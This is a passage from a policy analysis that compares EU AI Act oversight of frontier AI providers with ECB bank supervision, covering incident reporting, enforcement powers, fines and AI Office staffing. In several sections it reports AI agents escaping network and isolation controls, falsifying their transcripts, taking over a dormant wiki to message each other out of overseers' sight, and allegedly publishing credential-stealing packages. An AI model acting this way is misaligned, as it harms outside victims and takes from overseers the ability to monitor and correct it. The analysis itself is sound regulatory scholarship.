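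A fixed interval is also a poor fit for a model whose risks can change overnight. The Code's event-based updates are better suited, but the company decides whether an event is important enough to trigger one and only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". If a hacker publishes a method for bypassing a model's filters, two signatories could easily disagree about whether their case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined".

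### Models in use before release

In the example, the company's staff start using the model in March to write code and run experiments, and the AI Office gets the Model Report in June. The company must judge the risks of such use acceptable before staff start using the model, but it doesn't have to send the Office its test results then. For three months, the Office knows only that the model exists and what general methods the company follows. A company that already had a model on the market would have given a little more warning, because each Model Report includes the company's development plans for the next six months.

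The Act's coverage of this period is disputed. The lawyers in Constantin's article argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority, which would weaken the Office's position in the cases it is investigating. On another reading, a company that intends to sell a model in the EU must comply from the start of development, although enforcement cannot begin until the launch.

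The Hugging Face case shows how much depends on this. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a legal analysis by Maarten Herbosch, a member of the Commission's scientific panel, attributes the hack mainly to a model OpenAI didn't intend to release. About 1,200 agents were involved, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. They got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and from each other, and some falsified their transcripts. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were also involved, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way.

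Herbosch considers Sol's involvement the more natural basis for the duty to report. Once Sol's involvement had brought the incident within the Act, OpenAI also had to describe the unreleased model's part. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report to the AI Office, even though the victim would have suffered the same attack.

Models used only inside a company get lighter treatment on the assumption that they can't hurt anyone outside it, which turned out to be false in July. A full Model Report for every version a company tries internally would still be excessive, because most versions are never released and the volume of reports would make the few important ones hard to find. But a short notice when a company begins to rely on a much more capable model for its own work would take little effort and would let the AI Office ask questions while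 the answers could still make a difference.

Bank supervision has no real equivalent of this gap. A supervisor has authority over everything a bank does from the day the bank gets its licence, so a bank can't, for example, run a trading desk for three months before its supervisor has any authority over it.

### The incident deadlines

If something goes wrong, the European Commission's Code sets a deadline that depends on the harm. Suppose the company in the example learns on 1 July 2027 that its model was involved in an incident:

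| The model's involvement led to | First report due within | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 3 July |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days | 6 July |
| A person's death | 10 days | 11 July |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days | 16 July |

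The reporting deadline is longer for a death than for a cyberattack, probably because an attack may still be spreading and other organisations can protect themselves if they hear of it.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, however long ago the incident happened. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send further reports at least every four weeks. It must send the final report within 60 days after the resolution.

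The limits of 2 and 15 days come from the Code, although Fortune (2026) attributed them to Article 55 of the Act. The Act requires only that a company report "without undue delay". A company that hasn't signed the Code therefore has no fixed deadline and can more easily argue that its report wasn't late.

Banks face a tighter rule when their computer systems fail. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law that has applied since January 2025, thresholds such as the share of clients affected determine whether an incident is major. If it is, the bank normally has to send a first notice within 24 hours of discovering it.

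### Which incidents did OpenAI have to report?

The Commission and OpenAI have not always agreed on what needs a report. The hack of Hugging Face is the least controversial case. Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that, according to Commission officials, both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission of their incidents before the public knew. OpenAI later filed a formal report on the hack.

Yet even that report has a weak legal basis. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added the rules on models. As LawAI points out, only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face hack, and "property" seems to mean physical objects.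 The Commission's guidelines and the Code count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Neither is binding on a court, but the purpose of the rule supports this interpretation, because the AI Office can hardly watch for dangerous models if it doesn't hear about their attacks.

In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to leave messages for each other. On 7 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but wouldn't say when it did so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The spokesperson added that such reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

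Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. The spokesperson's confirmation is better evidence than the article on whether a report exists. Outsiders can't tell whether the report was on time without knowing its date.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a disused website full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the Code's categories. Nobody died, and the damage to property was slight at most. But a regulator worried about loss of control would want to know when agents find a place to communicate that their developer isn't monitoring.

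The sharpest dispute concerns RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. According to LawAI, OpenAI agents flooded it in May with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Independent security researchers made the incident public in September. A Commission spokesperson then told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI has said its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they tried to exploit security flaws.

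This looks like a cyberattack if the researchers are right, though it would still have to count as serious, and there may have been nothing to report if OpenAI is right. Outsiders can't tell from the public accounts whose version is correct. The episode still exposes a weakness in the rule, because the company decides whether an incident is serious, and the AI Office may hear about it only if someone else finds out. LawAI mentions another case, the breach of an Australian government health portal in June, where OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office.

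Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. That is plausible, but the company may also have been unaware in May of what its agents were doing, in which case the deadline would have started later. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed further incidents and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

The Commission could remove much of the doubt by amending its guidelines. LawAI wants them to state that attacks carried out by a model count, and that near misses count if they show a material increase in risk. It also suggests rewarding companies that report, possibly even with a "safe harbor" from sanctions like the one in aviation. This would probably lead to more reports of incidents like RubyGems, where a company is unsure whether the duty applies. But a company that had ignored obvious warnings could also escape a fine by reporting the result promptly, so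 the protection would have to cover the report but not the negligence that led to the incident.

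## What can each authority find out and compel?

When a company doesn't volunteer information, the Commission must use its formal powers. Each power has its own legal conditions, which determine how quickly the Commission can go from suspecting a problem to issuing an order.

### Information requests

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to draw up, and for any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

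The Commission can request information only to assess compliance. It can ask how a company arrived at its safety margin, but it would find it harder to justify asking whether the company is running out of money, even though a company in that position might be tempted to cut its testing short. Bank supervisors look at the business model first for a similar reason.

National security laws can require developers to redact parts of a Model Report, which may also leave gaps that the AI Office can't easily fill. US law matters most here because many leading developers are American. For example, if a developer has its government's weapons experts test whether a model gives useful help with nuclear weapons, and the government classifies the results, the AI Office might receive the conclusion that the risk is acceptable without the evidence for it. Such redactions are most likely for weapons and cyberattacks,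 where the potential harm is among the worst.

Article 91 makes no exception for foreign secrecy laws, so the Commission could still request the missing pages. But the company would have to break either EU law or its home country's law, and its managers would probably rather risk an EU fine than prosecution at home. The AI Office might do better to test the model itself.

### Testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or have independent experts do it. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the Office to consult the AI Board first, but the Office doesn't need the Board's agreement. It can evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance with the Act only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. This condition doesn't apply when it investigates an EU-level systemic risk from a systemic-risk model. Such an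 investigation typically follows an alert from the scientific panel, but the Office can also start one without an alert.

What officials ask for first may therefore depend on how they describe their concern. If they suspect that a company's cyber tests were too easy, they could treat this as a compliance question and start by asking for documents, or treat it as a cyber risk question and ask for access to the model straight away.

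The Act mentions access through an API (an interface programs use to exchange requests and answers) and access to source code. The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 specifies that access may include the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can set minimum response speeds so that a company can't delay the testers with a slow connection. It can also make the company switch off logs of the tests, which the company could otherwise use to learn the questions and train its next model on them.

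These powers are strong on paper. Experts with access to the model's parameters could retrain a copy to stop refusing requests, then measure what it can do. Bank inspectors can read every loan file, but they have no equivalent test because they can't put the bank through a real recession.

### Measures and binding commitments

If the Commission finds a problem, *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, allows it to request measures where "necessary and appropriate". It may ask a provider to:

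- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties on matters such as documentation and copyright, and require providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

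The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

The duties that the Commission can order a company to meet under Article 93 don't include those in Article 55, which apply only to systemic-risk models. The Commission can therefore tell a company to fix its copyright policy without evaluating the model, but must evaluate the model before requiring better safeguards against cyberattacks. This seems the wrong way round and may be a drafting mistake. The Commission can still fine a company for breaching Article 55, and the prospect of a fine may be enough to make the company comply. The wording of Article 93 would also allow the Commission to restrict a model without evaluating it first, but a court would be unlikely to consider a recall a proportionate response to a thin safety margin.

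The invented company with the cyber model shows how long the normal route could take. Suppose it had chosen a margin of 20 percent instead of 30 and released the model under the weaker safeguards. The AI Office asks for the results of earlier tests and sees that the company had underestimated its previous model by 30 percent. It consults the Board, obtains access and has experts test the new model, which scores 44 hours, above the company's own 40-hour threshold. The Commission then requests the stronger safeguards. Each step might take weeks, and customers can use the model throughout.

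The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could end in a fine. It may do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and a breach is apparent at first sight ("prima facie"). A company might argue in court that a regulation on procedure can't create a power to block a product. The Commission could reply that Article 93 of the Act already allows it to restrict models.

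A provider of a systemic-risk model can also avoid an order by offering to mitigate the risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the rules. A settlement is quicker than a dispute, but other companies learn less from it about what the law requires. If the provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

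### Fines

The Commission may fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, this ceiling applies if a company intentionally or negligently:

- breaches the relevant rules of the Act;
- fails to answer an information request, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a requested measure;
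- refuses access to a model for an evaluation.

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, of 1 percent or €7.5 million, for failing to provide information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. If it did, a company with damaging test results could cut its maximum fine by two thirds by refusing to hand them over.

The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 percent of turnover at more than €9 billion. The article also mentions periodic penalty payments, which authorities usually charge for each day of delay, but sets no rate.

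Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Investigative steps such as an information request restart this period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

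It may need much of that time. Christoph looks at the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first cases against large platforms within months, but none led to a fine in the first year. A fine for a badly tested AI model could therefore come after the company has replaced the model.

### What the ECB can find out

The ECB gets most of its supervisory powers from the regulation that set up the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), the euro area's system of bank supervision. Under the regulation, the ECB may require banks to provide all the information it needs for its supervisory tasks, including regular reports in a fixed format. It can also request information from companies to which a bank has outsourced work. Neither banks nor these companies can refuse on grounds of professional secrecy.

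ECB staff may also enter a bank's offices, examine and copy its records, and ask employees for explanations. They may arrive unannounced if the inspection requires it. If the bank tries to keep them out, national authorities must help them, sealing offices or records if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission. The judge checks that the inspection isn't arbitrary or excessive but cannot review whether it is necessary.

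Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act don't give the AI Office the power to enter offices or question staff. An official has to ask the company when its engineers first noticed that an agent had escaped, or hope that an employee comes forward. The company's written answer may be accurate and still leave out the message in which an engineer reported the escape. The time limit for reporting an incident runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so that message could show whether the report was late.

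The implementing regulation provides for companies to share information in real time through an API. The Commission could perhaps use this to track how often a company's filters block dangerous requests, which would be closer to the regular figures that banks supply.

### What the ECB can order

Article 16 of the SSM Regulation lists what the ECB can require of a bank, and Article 18 covers fines. The table shows the main powers and the Commission's closest equivalents over a provider.

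| The ECB can make a bank | The Commission's closest power over a provider |
|---|---|
| Hold more capital | None |
| Strengthen its risk management | Fines for breaching Article 55, or binding commitments |
| Submit a plan, with a deadline, to return to compliance | Binding commitments, if the provider offers them |
| Reduce the risk in its products and systems | Mitigation measures after an evaluation |
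| Limit its business or sell risky parts of it | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
| Stop paying dividends, or keep its profits | None |
| Limit bonuses | None |
| Report more often | Further information requests |
| Remove unsuitable members of its management body | None |
| Pay a fine of up to 10 percent of turnover, or twice what it gained from the breach | A fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

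Article 104 of the Capital Requirements Directive contains a similar list for national supervisors. *CHAPTER 2 Review Processes* reproduces the Directive's 2013 text, which has since been amended. Under that text, supervisors had to impose extra capital requirements in some cases, for instance if a bank's internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP) did not meet the legal requirements. The AI Act provides only that the Commission "may" request measures.

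The ECB can apply many of its measures in small steps. It can raise a bank's capital requirement by a tenth of a percentage point or restrict dividends for a year, which puts pressure on shareholders and managers in ways customers may not notice. The Commission has fewer options between a conversation and a serious intervention. It can impose a small fine, but only after formal proceedings, and it can't order an AI company to withhold bonuses until its security improves.

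The AI Act's ceiling on fines is also lower than the ECB's and isn't tied to the company's gain. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion earns an extra €1 billion by skipping tests and releasing a model three months early. The maximum fine is €300 million, so the company still profits unless the Commission also takes the model off the market. If a bank gained €1 billion from a comparable breach, the ECB could fine it up to €2 billion.

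### Licences and early action

A bank needs a licence before it can take deposits, whereas a provider of a general-purpose AI model needs no approval. The bank applies to the national authority, which drafts a decision if the bank meets the conditions. The ECB then has ten working days to object and can extend that period once.

A slow review keeps a new bank closed until the national authority has finished, whereas an AI model can go on sale while the AI Office is still reviewing it. But a bank's licence covers the company rather than each product, so a bank can usually launch a new type of mortgage without asking for approval. Requiring approval for every AI model before release would therefore be stricter in this respect than bank supervision.

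The ECB can also intervene before a bank has broken any rule. Under Article 16, it may act in three situations:

- the bank is in breach of its requirements;
- there is evidence that it is likely to breach them within the next 12 months;
- the supervisory review finds that its management, capital or liquidity doesn't ensure that it handles its risks soundly.

The hypothetical bank with the property loans was in the last situation. It met every minimum, but its supervisor still required more capital and an independent check of its model.

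The Commission can also act without a breach, but only to request mitigation when it has a serious concern about a systemic risk. It needs an evaluation to support that concern, while the ECB can rely on the judgement it reaches in its annual review, so the ECB has less to prove before it acts.

The ECB's ultimate sanction is to withdraw a bank's licence, but this is a poor threat in practice because it would close the bank and could hurt depositors and borrowers. The ECB must first consult the national authority, and the authorities responsible for winding up failing banks can delay the withdrawal. Withdrawing an AI model from the European market is less drastic because the company can still sell its other models. It is also less effective because the model may remain available elsewhere, and criminals abroad could use it to attack a European hospital.

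### The auditors' verdict on the ECB

Supervisors with plenty of powers can still be reluctant to use them. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined the ECB's review of banks in 2021, including a sample of ten banks with many bad loans (loans that borrowers have stopped repaying or probably won't repay in full). According to *ECB supervision of banks’ credit risk needs improvement*, the press release on the court's 2023 report, the ECB's assessments were generally of good quality, but the auditors' main criticism was of how the ECB used them.

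It didn't raise capital requirements in proportion to risk. For the riskiest banks, it consistently chose figures at the bottom of the range its old method allowed. If the range for the weakest banks ran from 3 to 4 percent, for example, a bank barely in that group and one close to failure might both have got 3 percent. The auditors also found that it repeatedly didn't escalate enough when credit risk stayed high and banks didn't fix their controls.

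In its reply, the ECB (2023) argued that higher risk doesn't always call for proportionately more capital, since an order to fix the underlying problem may work better. This is a fair point about any single bank, but it defends the overall pattern less well, because the auditors found that the ECB was also slow to escalate its other measures.

The ECB also defended its gradual approach to bad loans. Banks had €866 billion of them in early 2017, and the ECB thought that forcing banks to move faster could damage the economy, so it gave them time, and gave more time to those with the largest uncovered losses. The total fell by 48 percent by the end of 2020. The auditors accept that the ECB helped reduce older bad loans but say other factors did too.

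One detail in the reply suggests that a threat can work without a formal measure. Banks that hadn't set aside enough against old bad loans faced an increase in their Pillar 2 requirement. Most closed the gap before the decision, even though the increase would have required less capital. The ECB notes that an increase also affects a bank's ability to pay dividends and its standing with investors. Counting only the measures that a supervisor imposes therefore understates its influence. But the threat works only if banks believe it, and they are less likely to believe it if the supervisor habitually chooses the lowest available figure.

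The ECB accepted most of the auditors' recommendations, two of them only in part, and rejected one.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after supervisors saw its problems but hesitated to act. The Californian bank served technology companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, for a total of about 85 percent of all deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

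The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work weeks later. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of that review blames the bank's board and managers first, but it also describes how slowly supervisors acted:

| When | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 examinations | Noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk but issued no formal finding |
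| May 2021 | Rated the bank's liquidity "strong" |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity |
| May 2022 | Told the bank that its risk management programme was "not effective" |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on interest rate risk and planned another downgrade |
| February 2023 | Named the bank in a briefing to the Federal Reserve's Board as an example of a firm with significant risks |
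| March 2023 | Had not yet delivered an enforcement agreement after more than seven months of drafting |

When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Banking Dive, a trade publication, counts 54 findings since 2019. It explains that such findings aren't public and carry no fine, although a bank that ignores them may face public enforcement later. The bank could therefore accumulate findings for years with few consequences.

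The review found several reasons for the delay. Supervisors sought consensus and kept gathering evidence while the bank's condition got worse. Staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021, supervisors told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement on its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. The good ratings the bank had received when it was smaller also made later downgrades harder. The team that took over in 2021 hesitated to contradict a satisfactory rating that was only months old.

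The bank had also adjusted its self-assessment. In April 2022, when it exceeded its own limit for interest rate risk, it changed its assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money. From July, it repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, and its managers switched to less cautious assumptions. A signatory to the Code could likewise move a risk tier that its model had just exceeded. The AI Office would know about the change, but the Federal Reserve's supervisors also had much of the relevant information and still called the liquidity shortfall "operational". According to the review, the shortfall broke the rules and should have led to an order for immediate action.

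The Federal Reserve was judging itself, and its review attributes part of the problem to policies from before 2021, under an earlier head of supervision, though it acknowledges that their effect is hard to judge. Its *Key Takeaways* also concedes that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure. But a separate review by its inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) likewise found that the downgrades came only in August 2022, despite known weaknesses, and that examiners should have looked more closely at the risk from rising interest rates.

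The AI Office could easily develop the same habits. It starts with dialogue and has promised signatories more trust, which could protect a company much as an old rating protected the bank. The Office often has to carry out an evaluation before the Commission can order better safeguards, and a company can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. These steps guard against mistaken orders, which could cost a company months of sales. But a leading developer may replace its best model within seven months, the time the Federal Reserve spent on an agreement it never delivered.

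### What the supervisors have changed

The ECB set up an independent unit in 2022 to check whether its teams treat similar banks alike. In 2023, a group of outside experts recommended that the ECB use all its instruments, including measures to make banks tackle weak business models and governance. The ECB welcomed the report in a statement (Debrecen Sun, *ECB welcomes expert group recommendations on European banking supervision*). By early 2025, according to the consultancy iason (2025), it was promising to "move up the escalation ladder" to enforcement if banks didn't fix long-standing deficiencies.

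The ECB's new risk-by-risk method for the Pillar 2 requirement should also make the link between risk and capital clearer than the method the auditors criticised. But the ECB still seems cautious about raising the requirement, since it imposed only small increases in 2025 over loans to heavily indebted companies.

The Federal Reserve first responded by becoming stricter. Michael Barr, then its head of supervision, said in April 2023 that the aim was more "speed, force, and agility", and a lawyer for banks described to reporters an unusually intense focus on deposits and liquidity. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned an independent review of the failure and has been reorganising supervision. In June 2026, Campbell (2026, *Bowman*) reported that the Federal Reserve had settled on a new structure for its supervision division. In September, Bowman announced the review's initial findings,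 which she said supported new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

Bowman told Congress in her latest testimony that the independent review found supervisory action had failed to address SVB's vulnerabilities (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, 2026). The Federal Reserve had reached much the same conclusion in 2023, but then took more than three years to settle on the new structure. It won't be clear whether supervisors now act sooner until another bank is badly run.

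## Who does the reviewing, and with what expertise?

A supervisor can act early only if someone on its staff understands what a firm has submitted and is confident enough to object. One unit of about 40 people in the AI Office does most of this work for the most capable AI models, while more than 1,000 people at the ECB and many others at the national authorities do it for large euro-area banks.

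### How many people the AI Office has

Published staff figures for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they count different groups. Before the enforcement powers began, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had over 140 people, and that its AI safety unit had over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Vacancies or the date of the count could explain the difference between the two unit figures.

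The safety unit shares the work with a unit for regulation and compliance. Together they have 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That is about half the Office's staff. The European Commission lists other units for robotics, innovation, health and "AI for Societal Good". The Office also represents the Commission in international forums such as the G7 and G20, as the OECD notes.

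The AI Office has grown a good deal. About six months before providers' duties began, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, put its staff at around 85, with only around 30 working on the AI Act. He wanted more than 200.

The AI Office has been slow to hire. *Regulating AI Agents* cites reports that lengthy recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance nationalities left posts open, including senior ones. Candidates normally need EU citizenship, which rules out many researchers in London and San Francisco, and AI companies pay far more than the Office does. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two people left the Office in 2025 for Britain's AI Security Institute. The British government exempted its institute from much of the usual bureaucracy and gave it an initial £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5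 million. Europe has the stronger law, since the British institute cannot fine anyone, but at least in 2025 the AI Office had fewer technical staff.

### New duties from the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and to AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT fits both descriptions, because OpenAI builds it on its own models and the Commission has designated it a very large search engine.

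This makes some sense, because staff who have read a company's Model Report can check whether the filters it describes work in the product. But consumer products bring a different kind of work, such as checking whether chatbots tell users that they are machines and whether companies label deepfakes. People notice these things and complain about them, and the Office has opened a channel for complaints. Nobody outside a company is likely to complain about a thin safety margin for biological risk, so a small staff could easily spend its time on the consumer complaints instead.

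Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that the Commission planned to hire 53 people for its AI Office to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI products under a regulator's supervision. According to Politis, by summer 2026 the Commission expected about 40 more posts across the two enforcement units during 2027. If these posts are part of the same plan, most may go to the new duties, and the supervision of frontier models would gain little.

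### Where the figure of 160 comes from

The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports that the think tank compared the Office's projected staff and budget with the enforcement work ahead and found them inadequate. He doesn't give the calculation behind the figure of 160, so it is hard to judge whether 150 or 250 would have been just as defensible. According to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter in September 2026, which shows support for the figure but adds no evidence for it.

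Another 40 people would bring the two enforcement units to about 111 staff by the end of 2027. That would still be about 50 short of Pour Demain's target, which covers only work on general-purpose models, while the two units also do other work.

AI Founders expects such a small team to enforce the Act selectively, in response to complaints, until it grows. The Office's first months only partly match this prediction. In August it sent information requests to more than 30 companies, which looks more like a routine check than a response to complaints. But sending every company the same questions takes much less effort than reading the answers closely enough to find problems.

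### The Scientific Panel and hired evaluators

The AI Office can also call on the Scientific Panel, to which the Commission has appointed 60 independent experts. The panel first met shortly before the enforcement powers began. A European Parliament (2026) briefing describes the panel's purpose as centralising expertise to support the Office and any national authorities that request it. The Office also has a chief scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Kroet reported that this post was still vacant in May 2025, while the Code was being finished.

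The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel must name the provider and give the facts and its reasons. The Office would find it awkward to ignore a reasoned warning from its own experts, especially if something then went wrong. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider when its work requires it.

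Panel members have other jobs. If each gave one day a month, all 60 together would do the work of about three full-time staff. They must also be independent of AI providers, which is sensible but excludes many of the people who know frontier models best. The panel is therefore better suited to noticing a danger or settling a technical dispute than to reading every Model Report.

The Office hires contractors for practical testing. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender, divided into six lots, for help with monitoring compliance and assessing risks. Contracting gives the Office access to specialists it couldn't recruit, but Christoph considers the supply of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models even more limited than the Office's own staff. Signatories need outside evaluators too, so the best firm to test a model may have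 just been paid by the company that made it.

The Office gets some help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. National authorities contribute little, since only the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.

### How the ECB organises its supervisors

Bank supervision depends heavily on national authorities. Their staff work with ECB staff in a joint supervisory team for each large bank, led by an ECB coordinator. The national members know the local language, insolvency law and property market. The coordinator usually comes from a different country than the bank and normally moves to another bank's team after three to five years.

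After each rotation, the new coordinator needs months to understand a complicated bank. The ECB accepts this because supervisors who stay too long may come to share its managers' view of the bank, or hesitate to admit that they missed something earlier. A unit of 40 people would find it harder to rotate its staff. If only three of them understand biological risk, the same three will assess it at every company every year.

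Alongside the joint teams, the ECB has on-site inspectors and "horizontal" teams, which study one subject across many banks. Suppose ten banks lend to companies that build data centres. Nine expect between 2 and 3 percent of these loans to default, and the tenth expects 0.8 percent. The joint team for the tenth bank might find 0.8 percent plausible because the bank explains it well, but the horizontal team can see that the other nine banks expect a much higher rate. The ECB supervises about 110 banks, so it can make many such comparisons.

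The AI Office has far fewer companies to compare than bank supervisors do, but it is unusually well placed to compare them because it receives every signatory's Framework. If one company puts a cyber tier at 40 hours and another puts a similar one at 100, each can give reasons, and only the Office can read both sets. The comparison can't show whether either company is right, but it gives the Office a specific question to ask. This matters because the Office has fewer specialists than the companies it oversees.

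### Who pays

Banks pay for their own supervision. The ECB charges each bank an annual fee based on its size and risk, and in recent years these fees have totalled more than €600 million a year. Nearly all of it comes from the large banks, which pay an average of more than €5 million each. National authorities also charge their own fees.

AI providers pay no fee under the Act, so the AI Office depends on the EU budget. Kroet reported in 2024 that the Commission, when planning the Office, told member states that the 2021 to 2027 budget had no extra money for it. The Commission planned for about 100 staff, with 80 recruited from elsewhere and 20 moved from within the Commission.

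Hiring may not get easier under the next budget. Nine governments have objected to the Commission's proposal for 2,500 new posts across all its departments between 2028 and 2034, according to The Brussels Times' *Nine EU countries urge Commission to scrap plan*. A German minister called the plan "out of touch with reality" at a time when governments were cutting their own spending.

Those posts would cost an estimated €1.4 billion over seven years, or about €80,000 per post per year. At that rate, 160 AI supervisors would cost roughly €13 million a year. The real cost would be higher, since specialists are expensive and testing needs a lot of computing power. But even if it were three times as high, 15 providers could cover it for €2.6 million each a year, about half of what an average large bank pays the ECB. The Commission already charges the largest online platforms a supervisory fee under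 the Digital Services Act, but the EU would have to change the AI Act before AI providers could be charged one.

### Staff per firm

By a rough calculation, the two supervisors differ less in staff per supervised company than in total staff. The calculation uses the Code drafters' assumption that 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk models.

| | ECB | AI safety unit today | With 160 supervisors |
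|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 1,000 | About 40 | 160 |
| Supervised firms | About 110 | 5 to 15 | 5 to 15 |
| Staff per firm | About 10 | About 3 to 8 | About 11 to 32 |

Pour Demain's staffing target looks fairly modest compared with bank supervision. With 15 providers, it would give the AI Office about as many people per company as the ECB has per bank.

However, the ratio makes the AI Office look better staffed relative to bank supervisors than it is, because the ECB figure leaves out the national authorities, which supply much of the staff for the joint teams and most of the inspectors. If they add another ten people per bank, the number of supervisors per bank roughly doubles. On the other hand, some of the ECB's 1,000 staff handle licences or oversee how national authorities supervise smaller banks, so they don't all work on the 110 banks.

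Having few providers to supervise also saves less work than one might expect, because an office that tests for biological risk needs biologists, a secure place to work and a good set of tests whether it supervises one company or fifteen. Four specified risks require four kinds of specialist. Each additional company then adds relatively little work, because the same people can run the same tests on another model. The ECB has long had enough specialists to work this way. The AI Office, with 40 people, may have only a handful of specialists for each risk, and a single resignation could delay its work by months.

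The number of companies could change quickly. If 50 companies had systemic-risk models, the safety unit would have fewer than one person per company.

### What supervisors know

Bank supervisors work with settled knowledge. They have long records of losses, as well as textbooks and court rulings on most of the methods they use. A capable economist with no experience of banking can learn the job from colleagues and manuals in a few years. Most of what they learn will still be true when they move to the next bank.

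Little of this exists for AI. A cyber test that separated strong models from weak ones last year may be useless now because every new model passes it. The AI Office needs people who can design new tests, and they are scarce. *Regulating AI Agents* finds the shortage especially severe for agents, both in Brussels and in the member states. To test an agent, someone has to build a realistic setting with working tools, let the agent run for hours and then check whether it did the task or faked it.

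Most people with the expertise to review general-purpose AI models work for the companies under supervision. A provider's engineers have seen a model fail thousands of times, while an official may have had only a few weeks with it. When they disagree about whether a test revealed everything the model can do, the official will often have to concede or call in a contractor. The gap in expertise is smaller in banking because the supervisor has seen a hundred other banks.

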